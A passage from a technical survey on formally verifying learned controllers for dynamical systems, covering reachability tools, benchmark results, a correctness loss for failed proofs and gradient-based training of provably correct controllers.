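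### Splitting sets and controllers

Linear bounds tighten quickly as the set shrinks. For a product xy over a square with side w, the best upper and lower planes are w²/2 apart at the centre, so halving the side reduces the gap to a quarter. Li and colleagues' tool uses this in branch and bound. It bounds the property on a box, cuts the box in two if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this on the halves until it has proved every piece or run out of time. It usually cuts along the variable that most affects the bound, taking the box's width into account. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

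In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting the input into eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The added time is small here, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Splitting each axis into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for an oscillator with two state variables and a trillion for a drone with 12.

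Kresse and colleagues use cells that each have one fixed action, so the verifier needs no bound on the controller's output. In the scalar example, let the cells be 0.1 wide and the controller subtract half the value at the cell's midpoint.

- The first cell, [0.8, 0.9], has the action 0.425, and its states move to [0.375, 0.475].
- The second cell, [0.9, 1], has the action 0.475, and its states move to [0.425, 0.525].
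- Each of these intervals crosses a cell border, so the verifier cuts it there. The four pieces end up between 0.175 and 0.275.

This result is exact for the stepped controller and lies well inside the target. However, two intervals have become four in one step. A verifier can limit this growth by merging pieces that fall into the same cell, but in more than one dimension the box around two pieces usually contains states that were in neither piece. The stepped controller also differs from 0.5x, and its final states are more spread out. The cells simplify only the controller, so any error in the motion between readings remains.

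### What a failed proof can mean

Wang and Zhu distinguish three possible causes when a proof fails.

- The controller really does violate the specification at a reading. With k = 0.2 in the scalar example, the final state lies between 0.512 and 0.64, so every rollout misses the target.
- The violation happens between readings, as when the oscillator jumps across its obstacle within one period.
- The controller is correct but the computed sets are too large, as with interval arithmetic and k = 0.5.

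A reinforcement learning algorithm that samples only the readings can detect the first problem but not the other two. Wang and Zhu conclude that individual failing rollouts are a poor basis for repairing a controller. A proof can fail even when no rollout does. Wang and Zhu's first oscillator controller reached its target in extensive simulations, but the sets the verifier computed kept expanding, so it could not confirm arrival.

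Errors of this kind accumulate because each period starts from the enlarged set that the previous one produced. The shape of the sets alone can cause this growth, even when the verifier keeps track of every dependence on the action. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees in each period. After one turn, a square needs an upright box √2 times as wide to contain it, and the verifier then rotates that larger box. After eight periods the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect. A linear Taylor model avoids it here because it can represent a tilted square exactly.

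Taylor models reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Shen and Chou ran their verifier on a drone with a neural network controller for up to five times their usual horizon, the computed sets became infinitely large in 42% of the test cases. Splitting the starting set along the three rotation angles lowered this to 24%.

If the controller is wrong, a single concrete run can prove it. CORA, another tool in the 2026 competition, simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If one of them violates the specification, CORA computes a rigorous enclosure of that run, because a numerical simulation is only approximate. CROWN-Reach refuted a double-pendulum controller with one run from a corner of the starting box. If no violation turns up, the engineer still cannot tell whether there is a rare violation or the bound is loose. Finer splitting is a sensible next step because it shrinks approximation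 errors and makes real violations easier to find.

### Limits that no verifier can escape

The theorem that Kresse and colleagues cite on hybrid systems comes from *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (1995) by Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya. It shows that an algorithm can always decide whether an initialized rectangular automaton can ever reach a given set of states. In these automata, each variable changes at a rate between fixed bounds, independently of the others, and takes a new starting value whenever its bounds change. No such algorithm exists for slightly richer classes, such as systems of clocks with a single stopwatch (a clock that can pause) added.

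The theorem is about exact answers for every system in a class, with no limit on the length of a run. It allows sound verifiers that sometimes return "not proved". It also does not by itself cover a check over a fixed number of periods, which can be as easy as the two-step scalar example. Wang and Zhu call controller verification "undecidable in general", but the 1995 result alone does not establish this for their own problem, where T is fixed in advance.

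Neural networks also make verification computationally harder. Sasaki and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that verifying a single pass through a ReLU network, with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, is NP-complete. The problem is always solvable, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. Each ReLU is either on or off, so n ReLUs can divide the inputs into up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear formula. In a closed loop, the network runs again at every reading, so 100 ReLUs over 50 readings involve 5,000 on-off choices. The verifier must also account for the machine's motion between readings. Linear bounds avoid enumerating the combinations but give a looser answer.

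### What current tools can prove

The 2026 competition ran four tools on the same hardware. It had 12 benchmark systems, some with several controllers or starting conditions. The table shows some of Sasaki and colleagues' results for three of the tools. A time means that the tool proved the property.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
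| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227 s, smaller start | not proved | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | no result | not proved |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |

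The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA proved the drone's property in about half a minute, but it could prove the property for the cart-pole, which has fewer variables, only after each side of the starting box was cut to 40% of its length, leaving less than 3% of the volume. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this frequent exchange between network and machine widens the bounds. CROWN-Reach, however, needed 1,024 pieces for the drone, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting box one hundredth as wide along each axis.

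No tool has solved the docking benchmark, although its equations of motion are linear. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, which sets a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. They note that this limit is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. That may be only part of the explanation, since CORA's computed sets exploded in size over time while its simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach could prove the property when the range of starting velocities was halved.

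The fourth tool, immrax, models a controller that updates continuously instead of once per period. This changed the verdict for a single pendulum, where the other three tools proved the property and immrax found a violation. Both verdicts can be right because they apply to different closed loops. For another benchmark, attitude control, the report's table lists a violation for immrax but the text describes a proof, so that entry is best ignored.

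All the controllers were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers that examine a network in isolation can handle some much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Li and colleagues' tool settled all 50 cases of an adaptive cruise control benchmark, proving 34 and refuting 16. These results cover single passes through a network and do not carry over to hundreds of rounds of feedback. For closed loops, the list of solved cases hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

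The two navigation controllers show how much the verifier's task depends on the controller. Both steer the same robot around the same obstacle to the same goal, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of uncertain states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach divided the starting box into 640 pieces for the first but only 25 for the second.

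## The correctness loss: how far a proof is from succeeding

Even when a proof fails, the verifier has computed a chain of sets whose positions show how close the proof came to succeeding. Wang and Zhu turn these positions into a single number, the correctness loss, which they define first for one state, then for a box of states, and finally for a whole symbolic rollout.

### From one state to a whole rollout

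For a single linear inequality, the loss of a state s is the amount by which s breaks it:

L(s, A·s ≤ b) = max(A·s − b, 0).

The loss for two conditions joined by "and" is the larger of their two losses, because both must hold. For "or", it is the smaller, because one is enough. The loss for the whole predicate is zero exactly when the state satisfies it.

The oscillator state (−0.28, 0.27) is inside the obstacle. A state is safe if x₁ ≤ −0.3, x₁ ≥ −0.25, x₂ ≤ 0.2 or x₂ ≥ 0.35, and this state misses those conditions by 0.02, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.08 respectively. Only one condition has to hold, so the loss is the smallest miss, 0.02. A final state must satisfy all of the target's inequalities, so (0.08, −0.02), whose x₁ is 0.03 too large, has a loss of 0.03.

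The sets in a symbolic rollout are Taylor models, which can be tilted or curved. Wang and Zhu put a box around each one before measuring its loss. The loss of a box is meant to be the loss of the worst state in it. This is easy to compute for a single inequality, because a linear expression is largest at the corner of the box with the upper end of every variable that has a positive coefficient and the lower end of every variable that has a negative one. Li and colleagues' verifier reverses this rule to find the lowest value of a linear bound. For longer predicates, Wang and Zhu combine the box losses of the individual inequalities with the same maximum and minimum as before.

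For example, the box with x₁ in [−0.29, −0.27] and x₂ in [0.25, 0.30] lies inside the obstacle. Its losses for the four alternatives are 0.03, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10, so its loss is the smallest of these, 0.03, which is how far left the box would have to move to clear the obstacle. The obstacle is only 0.05 wide, so no single state in the box has a loss above 0.025. The combined rule therefore gives slightly more than the worst state's loss.

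The loss of a symbolic rollout S₀, S₁, …, S_T is the largest of all the box losses that matter:

L(rollout, ψ) = max( L(S_T, φ1), L(S₁, φ2), …, L(S_T, φ2) ).

The first term measures how far the last set misses the target, and the others measure how far the sets intrude into unsafe states. S₀ does not appear because S₁ covers the whole first period, including its first instant. If the box above is the twelfth set, the last box misses the target by 0.02 and no other set enters an unsafe state, then the rollout's loss is 0.03. For Wang and Zhu's first oscillator controller, whose computed sets kept expanding, the first term was the largest.

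### Why zero loss is a proof

If a box has zero loss for a predicate, every state in the box satisfies that predicate. For a single inequality, zero loss means that the largest value of A·s − b over the box is at most zero, so the inequality holds for every state. For an "and", both parts have zero loss, so both hold throughout the box. For an "or", at least one part has zero loss, so that part holds throughout the box. Repeating this reasoning covers predicates of any length.

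Suppose a rollout's loss is zero. No term in the loss is negative, so every term is zero. Every state in every box is then safe, and every state in the last box lies in the target. Since the boxes contain all rollouts from the permitted starts, each of these rollouts satisfies ψ.

A correct controller can still have a positive loss. The controller that halves its state at every step is correct, but its loss under interval arithmetic is 0.05. Putting boxes around the reachable sets can also make the loss positive. Suppose the reachable states form the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and an obstacle occupies x from 0.7 to 0.9 and y from 0.1 to 0.3. A Taylor model can represent the line exactly, and the line is well clear of the obstacle. The box around the line is the whole unit square, which contains the obstacle and has a loss of 0.3.

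A positive loss therefore doesn't show whether any rollout fails, but a verifier can sometimes determine this from the same boxes. In *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) start from the signed score of signal temporal logic, which is positive when a run satisfies a formula by a margin and negative when it violates the formula. They apply the rules for "and" and "or" to intervals to get lower and upper bounds on the score of every run inside the boxes. All runs satisfy the formula if the lower bound is at least zero, and all violate it if the upper bound is negative.

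The correctness loss depends only on the lower bound. It is zero if that bound is non-negative, and otherwise it is the bound's absolute value. Bounds of [−0.3, −0.1] and [−0.3, 0.4] both give a loss of 0.3, though the first pair shows that the controller fails on every run and the second leaves both success and failure possible. Keeping the upper bound as well would add little computation. In a monitoring test on a small blimp, Baird and colleagues' interval calculation took 7.3 milliseconds per time step, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary score.

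### When no single alternative covers the box

An "or" can produce a positive loss even when the box is exact and every state in it is safe. Let a state be safe if

x ≤ 0 or y ≤ 0 or x + y ≥ 1.

The unsafe region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The box has x in [1, 2] and y in [−0.5, 0.5]. Every state in the box is safe, because y ≤ 0 in its lower half and x + y ≥ 1 in its upper half, where x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.

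The loss looks for the worst state separately for each alternative:

- x ≤ 0 fails by 2 on the right-hand edge.
- y ≤ 0 fails by 0.5 on the top edge.
- x + y ≥ 1 fails by 0.5 at the lower left corner, where x + y = 0.5.

The loss is min(2, 0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. The top edge and the lower left corner are different places, and no state fails both conditions at once, but the minimum ignores where each number came from, so the loss is still positive. Cutting the box along y = 0 brings the loss to zero, since each half then satisfies one alternative throughout. Without the cut, the box would have to move 0.5 to the right before its loss reached zero.

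The calculation is exact if all the inequalities are at their worst in the same corner. Baird and colleagues prove this for formulas without "not" whose conditions all become easier to satisfy as the state variables increase, such as "x ≥ 1 or y ≥ 1". Outside this class the bounds can be loose, though they rarely were in the one test reported. For a simple system with position, velocity and small disturbances, the interval matched the exact range of scores at 107 of 119 time steps and was at most 10% too wide at 116 of them. The exact calculation took about ten times as long.

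Avoiding the oscillator's obstacle is also an "or" of four alternatives, each at its worst on a different side of a box. Even so, a box that avoids the obstacle always has zero loss. If the box and the obstacle overlapped in both their x₁ and x₂ ranges, a point with x₁ from the first overlap and x₂ from the second would lie in both. A box that avoids the obstacle therefore has no overlap with it in at least one variable. In that variable the whole box lies on one side of the obstacle, so one alternative holds throughout the box.

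The argument works for any number of axis-aligned rectangular obstacles, because avoiding all of them is an "and" of separate conditions. It needs straight gaps along the axes, so it fails for a triangle with a slanted side. It also fails for a target made of two adjoining pieces. For example, the interval [0.5, 1.5] lies inside the target "x in [0, 1] or x in [1, 2]" but has a loss of 0.5. The engineer can avoid this by writing the target as [0, 2].

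### Overlap and Wasserstein distance

In 2021, Wang and colleagues had already scored failed proofs in two other ways. One, a geometric measure, gives separate scores for safety and for the goal. If the computed sets overlap the danger zone, the safety score is minus the size of the overlap; otherwise, it is the squared distance between them. The goal score uses the opposite signs, so overlap with the goal is positive and squared distance from it is negative. The search maximises a weighted sum of the two scores and requires both to be non-negative.

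Their other measure uses the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions. The distance from the last computed set to the goal is the smallest average distance that sand spread evenly over the set would have to travel to end up spread evenly over the goal. The search minimises this distance minus a multiple of the corresponding distance from the danger zone.

The three measures rank controllers differently. In the table the target is the interval [0, 1], and each row is a possible final set.

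| Final set | Correctness loss (lower is better) | Geometric goal score (higher is better) | Wasserstein distance from target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.45, 0.55] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| [0.2, 1.2] | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| [−1, 2] | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| [3, 4] | 3 | −4 | 3 |

Only the first set proves arrival, because only it lies inside the target. The geometric score ranks it third and ranks [−1, 2] first, although that set is three times as wide as the target and extends past it on both sides. Wasserstein distance penalises such a wide set, but it is smallest when the final set matches the target exactly, so it ranks [0.2, 1.2] slightly ahead of the first set.

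The geometric score for safety stops changing once the computed sets cover the whole obstacle. The oscillator's obstacle has an area of 0.0075, so any set that covers it scores −0.0075. The correctness loss still changes in this case. For a box with x₁ in [−0.4, −0.15] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.45], which covers the obstacle, the loss is 0.15, and it falls to 0.14 when the box moves 0.01 to the left. The Wasserstein measure compares only the last set with the danger zone, so a collision halfway through the run does not affect it. Wang and colleagues detect such collisions with a separate yes-or-no condition, which gives the search no direction.

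They prefer the Wasserstein distance in theory because it is convex in the distribution of final states, and they use this convexity to bound how far from the best possible value the search can stall. However, their objective subtracts one such distance from another, and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. In the experiments, neither measure was clearly faster. The cruise control search took about 64 updates with Wasserstein distance and 62 with the geometric measure, and the oscillator search took about 55 and 65, respectively. The number of updates varied more between runs with Wasserstein distance.

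With both measures, the search stops when the computed sets avoid the danger zone and overlap the goal. This proves safety for the whole starting set, but not arrival at the goal. Some rollouts may end in the part of the last set that lies outside the goal, and the overlap might consist entirely of extra states that no rollout reaches. Wang and colleagues therefore need their second search, which divides the starting set and keeps only the certified pieces. Arrival is proved for a piece only if its computed set lies entirely inside the goal at some moment.

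Besides tightening the enclosures, this search can discard starts from which the controller actually misses the goal. It may also find no piece that passes, since overlap does not guarantee that one exists. The search kept only 60% of the starting box for the oscillator controller trained with the geometric measure, but kept the whole box for both controllers in the cruise control test. Wang and Zhu's loss requires containment from the beginning, so a loss of zero needs no second search, but their method cannot return a controller that works on only part of the starting set.

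### What the largest term conceals

Because the loss is a maximum, only its largest term determines its value. In the earlier oscillator example, the twelfth box intrudes into the obstacle by 0.03 and the last box misses the target by 0.02. If the intrusion stays the same, the loss is 0.03 whether a parameter change brings the last box fully inside the target or makes it miss by 0.029. The loss therefore gives the search no reason to prefer one change over the other until the intrusion is reduced.

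The loss also doesn't measure how much of a single box lies inside the target. With the target [0, 1], the sets [0.5, 1.2] and [1.1, 1.2] both have a loss of 0.2, although most of the first lies in the target and none of the second does. The loss also depends on the units. If the cruise control car ends with its gap 5 outside the goal range and its speed 0.4 outside, the loss is 5, regardless of the speed. If the gap were measured in units a hundred times larger, the speed would determine the loss instead. A loss of zero means the same in any units, but the engineer's choice of scale determines which fault the search works on first.

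Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. To avoid it, a score for "and" must rise when any one of several equal, non-zero terms rises. Such scores exist, but Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that every score for "and" lacks at least one of three other properties: having the right sign, being smooth everywhere, and equalling r whenever all its terms equal r. With two terms, if one is zero and the other positive, the sign rule forces the score to be zero, so the score is flat at the origin along both axes. A smooth function that is flat there along both axes is also flat along the diagonal, but the third property requires the score to rise along the diagonal at the same rate as its terms.

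They designed a score that removes shadowing in this sense and is smooth wherever a single term is the lowest, and tested it on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two regions. The task was satisfied 20–25% faster with this score than with the ordinary one. But without extra guidance, the learning algorithm found a feasible solution in only 60% of 25 runs with the new score, compared with 84% with the ordinary one. Credit for partial progress can also lead a search towards a solution that the robot cannot carry out.

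Because the correctness loss is never negative, a simpler repair is to add up the losses of all the boxes instead of taking the largest. The sum is zero exactly when every loss is zero, so the proof of soundness still works, and reducing any box's loss reduces the sum. But the sum no longer measures a distance, and a hundred intrusions of 0.001 add up to more than a single one of 0.05.

Averages and smooth approximations need more care. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a generalised mean so that all times and all parts of the formula influence the search, with most weight on the worst violations. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-dSTL*, point out that such a mean gives a brief violation less and less weight as the run grows longer. The log-sum-exp function, a common smooth substitute for the maximum,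 has a more serious fault because it can exceed the maximum of m values by up to log(m)/β, where β sets its sharpness. With 100 equal values and β = 10, the excess is 0.46. In a signed score, where "or" and "eventually" take a maximum, this excess can make a failed run look successful.

Damera and colleagues replace it with a smooth function that never exceeds the true score and gives weight only to values close to the worst. When they lengthened a simulated robot-arm run from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the weight on the violating moments fell from 0.22 to 0.04 with a corrected version of log-sum-exp but stayed at 1 with their function. In a second task, a solver using plain log-sum-exp returned a path that broke the specification, and one using the new function returned a path that satisfied it. Both tests scored single sampled runs rather than sets, but a loss over boxes combines its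 terms with the same maxima and minima.

The correctness loss is zero for any controller that passes verification, whether it passes barely or by a wide margin. Shen and Chou instead use a loss that penalises the growth of the computed sets, so it is still lower for tighter sets after the proof has succeeded.

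## Gradient search with the verifier in the loop

Once every failed proof has a loss, a search can adjust the parameters θ by gradient descent. It finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest, takes a small step that way and runs the verifier again. Finding that direction is difficult because a reachability program such as Flow* returns only sets, with no information about how they would move if one coefficient of the controller were slightly larger.

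### VEL's algorithm

Wang and Zhu obtain this information by running the verifier on slightly altered controllers. VEL starts with a controller already trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that favours the target and penalises unsafe states. It then repeats these steps.

1. Run the verifier on the current controller and compute the correctness loss L(θ).
2. If the loss is zero, add the controller to a list of verified controllers.
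3. Draw N random vectors ω₁, …, ω_N, each with one normally distributed entry per parameter. For each vector, verify the two controllers with parameters θ + νωₖ and θ − νωₖ, where ν is a small number, and combine their losses into an estimate of the gradient:

 g = (1/N) Σ [ L(θ + νωₖ) − L(θ − νωₖ) ] / ν · ωₖ.

4. Replace θ with θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

If a perturbation ω lowers the loss and its opposite raises it, the difference in step 3 is negative, so subtracting g moves θ in the direction of ω. The formula divides by ν although the two controllers are 2ν apart, so g is about twice the gradient, and a smaller η offsets this. As printed, the loop has no exit and keeps collecting verified controllers, but Wang and Zhu describe it in the text as running until it finds one.

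Each update takes 2N + 1 runs of the verifier, one for the current controller and two for each random vector. With N = 10, that is 21 symbolic rollouts. The runs are independent, so a computer with enough processors can do them in parallel. The estimate gets worse as the controller gains parameters, because g is a combination of only N vectors. Ten random vectors can span a space of nine parameters, but they span at most ten dimensions of a space of 500.

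### From correct to provable

The scalar system x⁺ = x − kx, for which interval arithmetic could not prove the gain k = 0.5, shows what one step can achieve. The final set has to fit inside [−0.4, 0.4]. For any positive gain k, interval arithmetic computes it as

[0.8 − 2k + 0.8k², 1 − 1.6k + k²].

At k = 0.5 this is [0, 0.45], and the loss is 0.05. To find the slope, the search verifies two neighbours. The loss is 0.0441 at k = 0.51 and 0.0561 at k = 0.49, a difference of −0.012 over a distance of 0.02, so the slope is −0.6. A gradient step of size 1/6 then gives

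k = 0.5 + 0.6/6 = 0.6.

The computed set is now [−0.112, 0.4], which just fits inside the target. The loss is zero and the proof succeeds. (A real verifier rounds its results outwards, so it would need a gain very slightly above 0.6.)

Both gains were correct, so rollouts alone would have given no reason to change the first one. The new computed set is wider than the old one (0.512 against 0.45), but the stronger control has moved it towards the middle of the target. Every gain from about 0.37 to 1.63 satisfies the specification, but this verifier can prove it only for gains from 0.6 to 1, a little under a third of the range.

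### Controllers as short programs

VEL's controllers are programs made of "if" statements and linear formulas. A program is either a single linear formula (or a constant), or it has the form "if b ≥ 0 then C else E", where b is a linear expression in the state, C is a linear formula and E is another program of the same kind. For the oscillator, reinforcement learning produced

if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0
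then u = 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35
else u = 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71.

In the middle of the starting box, at (−0.5, 0.5), the condition evaluates to −7.9, so the "else" formula applies and gives an action of about −3.5. At x₂ = 0.2, the level of the obstacle's lower edge, the program switches formulas at x₁ ≈ −0.18, just beyond the obstacle. In both the search and the proof, VEL's smooth blend of the two branches takes the place of the hard switch:

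u = σ(b) · C + (1 − σ(b)) · E,

where the sigmoid function σ rises from 0 to 1 as b goes from strongly negative to strongly positive. The certificate therefore applies to the blended program.

The controller has nine parameters. A Taylor model represents linear formulas exactly, so the controller introduces approximation errors only through one sigmoid and the products around it. A network with two layers of 20 neurons, the size that Wang and Zhu used for comparison, has 40 sigmoids and about 500 parameters, and the errors from its first layer pass through its second. On the oscillator, two verifiers for neural network controllers, Verisig and ReachNN*, each took more than 100 seconds to compute the reachable sets for a simple two-layer network. Computing them for VEL's final program took 1.7 seconds. Each update needs 21 runs, which one after another would take more than 35 minutes for the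 network and 37 seconds for the program.

The reinforcement learning stage chooses both the program's structure and its numbers, but VEL's search changes only the numbers. If a correct controller needs three branches and the starting program has two, gradient descent cannot add the third.

### Fourteen benchmarks

In their 2023 experiments, Wang and Zhu obtained verified controllers for all 14 of their benchmarks. Seven of the initial controllers passed verification without changes. The other seven had performed well in tests but failed verification, and the search repaired them in 2 to 196 seconds. The table shows these seven, with the faster of the two network verifiers in the last column.

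| Benchmark | Verifying the final program | Whole search | Proof for a network controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (small test system) | 27.3 s | 86.6 s | 49 s |
| B5 (small test system) | 0.6 s | 2.0 s | 31 s |
| Oscillator | 1.7 s | 25.7 s | none |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.6 s | 196.0 s | 1,512 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 2.2 s | 16.5 s | 697 s |
| Unicycle car | 0.8 s | 16.5 s | none |
| Cart on a spring | 0.9 s | 150.9 s | none |

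The searches took between 3 and 175 times as long as verifying the final controller once. Wang and Zhu repeated them with five random seeds. They plotted the average loss for six of the seven systems, and it fell to zero in all six.

On 10 of the 14 benchmarks, at least one of the network verifiers succeeded. Wang and Zhu caution that they don't intend this as a comparison of the tools. VEL handles only programs, and the networks were different controllers for the same tasks. Half of the programs, but none of the networks, had also been adjusted to suit their verifier. They conclude only that verifying programs repeatedly inside a training loop is practical, whereas verifying networks that way often was not. On one system, ReachNN* ran for more than 13,000 seconds and produced sets too loose to use.

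The speed argument for programs has weakened since then. In the 2026 competition, three tools each proved a network controller for adaptive cruise control in about three seconds or less, although the network and the exact property may differ from those of 2023. The experiments also started from controllers that already worked in simulation, so they are good evidence that the search can make a nearly provable controller provable, but they don't show how well it would do starting from a poor controller.

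### Differentiating the verifier

A verifier can also supply the gradient directly. CROWN builds its bounds from additions, multiplications and comparisons, so automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, can apply the chain rule through these operations. One backward pass then gives the slope for every parameter. In the scalar example, differentiating the upper end 1 − 1.6k + k² gives −1.6 + 2k, which is −0.6 at k = 0.5, without verifying any neighbouring controller.

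In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained controllers this way, starting from random parameters and using no reward from the environment. At each update they passed the starting box through every step of the closed loop, then minimised a weighted sum of terms including the overlap of the boxes with the goal and the obstacles, the distance from the centre of each box to the goal, and the volume of the boxes.

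Unlike a correctness loss, this sum does not have to reach zero. It includes the distance to the goal at every step, even the first, so it stays positive for any vehicle that starts away from the goal. One drone controller finished training with a loss of 2,382, although none of its boxes touched an obstacle. A separate check of the boxes determines whether the controller passes verification.

Chaudhury and colleagues compared their method with their own version of Wang and colleagues' 2021 method, which estimates gradients numerically. On the oscillator, training took 44.5 seconds with CROWN's gradients and 187.6 seconds with numerical ones. This comparison is a single timing on a system with two state variables, and it did not include VEL.

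The methods differed more clearly on a harder task, in which a unicycle, a simple vehicle with a position and a heading, had to drive from near (0, 1) to a goal around (7, 7), past two obstacles. Training with numerical gradients did not work well for either a linear controller or a network. With CROWN's gradients, a linear controller avoided the obstacles in every sampled run, but its computed boxes touched one of them, so its safety was not proved. A network with three hidden layers, though more complicated, was proved safe, reaching the goal in 24 steps with every box clear of the obstacles.

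These boxes cover the vehicle only at the readings, because the model jumps from one reading to the next. The vehicle has to travel at least 0.38 per step on average and the obstacles are 1 wide, so a path could still cut across an obstacle's corner between two readings.

In the most instructive experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers, one with a weight of 4 on the volume of the boxes and the other with a weight of 0.05, and changed nothing else. The two vehicles behaved almost identically, and sampling suggested that their true reachable sets were almost identical too, but CROWN computed much tighter boxes for the controller trained with a weight of 4.

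A small example shows how this can happen. For x between −1 and 1, the networks

ReLU(0.5x + 1) − 1  and  ReLU(0.5x) − ReLU(−0.5x)

both compute 0.5x. CROWN bounds ReLU(0.5x + 1) − 1 exactly, because the neuron's input is always positive. In ReLU(0.5x) − ReLU(−0.5x), both neurons switch at x = 0, and with a slope of α = 0.5 for the lower lines the bounds are 0.5x ± 0.25. No test run could distinguish the two networks, but a penalty on the size of the computed set favours the one that CROWN can bound exactly.

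### Learned models and planning

So far the engineer has known the equations of motion. Shen and Chou also consider machines for which a neural network has to learn them from data. A computer can differentiate their verifier, DiffReach, from end to end. To train a model of the motion, they minimise

prediction error + λ · log(1 + W),

where W is the sum of the widths of all computed boxes, over every step and every state variable, and λ sets how much tightness counts. An untrained network can produce enormous boxes, and the logarithm keeps them from swamping the prediction error. At W = 999, for example, a small change in W has only a thousandth of the effect it would have near W = 0. Training can still become unstable over long rollouts, so Shen and Chou begin with predictions one step ahead and lengthen them gradually.

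Shen and Chou train controllers with the same penalty, but replace the prediction error with the difference from recorded runs of a conventional controller. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block across a surface and flying a drone. On 1,000 random starting boxes, the penalised networks predicted and tracked almost as well as ordinary ones, and their computed sets were much tighter. For the drone's controller, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.86 times that of densely sampled runs. Over runs five times as long, the ratio rose to 18.6, or to 6.2 after splitting the starting set. Both figures exclude the cases in which the sets became infinite. They call the method "certified training", a common name for training with guaranteed bounds. The bounds hold for the networks it produces, but the training does not prove that those networks satisfy a particular specification.

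DiffReach can also guide a planner while the robot is running. The planner tries many sequences of actions, computes the reachable sets for each, and scores it by

task cost + C · max(0, −G),

where G is negative if the sets violate a safety constraint or grow too large. It refines the best sequence by gradient descent, the robot carries out the first few actions, and the planner starts again from the new state.

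The reachable sets are sound bounds on where the learned model can go during the current plan, for a given amount of uncertainty about the present state. If they avoid the obstacle, the model avoids it for the length of that plan. But the constraint is only a penalty in the score, so the best available plan may still violate it, and the sets don't prove that the whole series of plans ends at the goal. Shen and Chou therefore evaluate the planner by how often it succeeds. Under small disturbances, it did about as well as ordinary planning. Under large ones, planning with reachable sets and penalised models succeeded more often, while ordinary planning with ordinary models deteriorated badly, especially on the drone. On a real robot arm, the planner produced about 10 plans per second, or 5 with the gradient refinement, but Shen and Chou evaluated that test only qualitatively.

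### Guarantees about reward

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) surround each measured state with a small box of possible sensor errors, compute the set of actions the network might take in response, and penalise the width of that set alongside the usual objective. During training the sets pass through the networks but not through the equations of motion, and a reachability program checks the closed loop afterwards.

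For most of their tasks, it certifies a lower bound on the total reward, valid for every sensor error within the allowed range. In the scalar example, let the reward at each reading be −|x|, without discounting. At k = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives sets whose largest values are 1, 0.6 and 0.45, so the total reward is at least −2.05. The true worst case is −1.75. Such a bound does not prove that the system reaches its target. A run through the states 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 would have a total reward of −2.0, which satisfies the bound, but it would end outside the target. Proving that the system reaches the target requires checking the sets themselves against it.

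Reachability analysis could verify controllers trained this way for sensor errors up to nine times as large as for controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Wendl and colleagues also tested controllers trained against particular simulated sensor attacks. These controllers resisted the attacks used in training, but their guaranteed reward was no better than that of ordinarily trained controllers.

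Wendl and colleagues trained their navigation controller with CORA's set representation, but three other tools could also verify it. Tuning a controller to one verifier's approximations therefore does not necessarily prevent other verifiers from proving it correct.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a system that learns a model of the environment and, during training, passes sets of states through the controller and this model for many steps. Training reduces the gap between the normal reward and the guaranteed worst-case reward.

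In a small example from the CAROL paper, the state starts at 1, the action equals the measured state, the next state is the old state plus the action plus random noise, and the reward is the state plus the action. With perfect measurements, the total reward over two steps averages 6. If each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.5, the worst case is an action of 0.5 from state 1, then an action of 1 from state 1.5, so CAROL can guarantee an average total of 4.

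This guarantee is probabilistic because the learned model may be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed reward falls by an amount proportional to 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, where δ is the chance that the model's error exceeds its stated limit in one step and T is the number of steps. With δ = 0.001 and T = 100, this factor is about 0.095.

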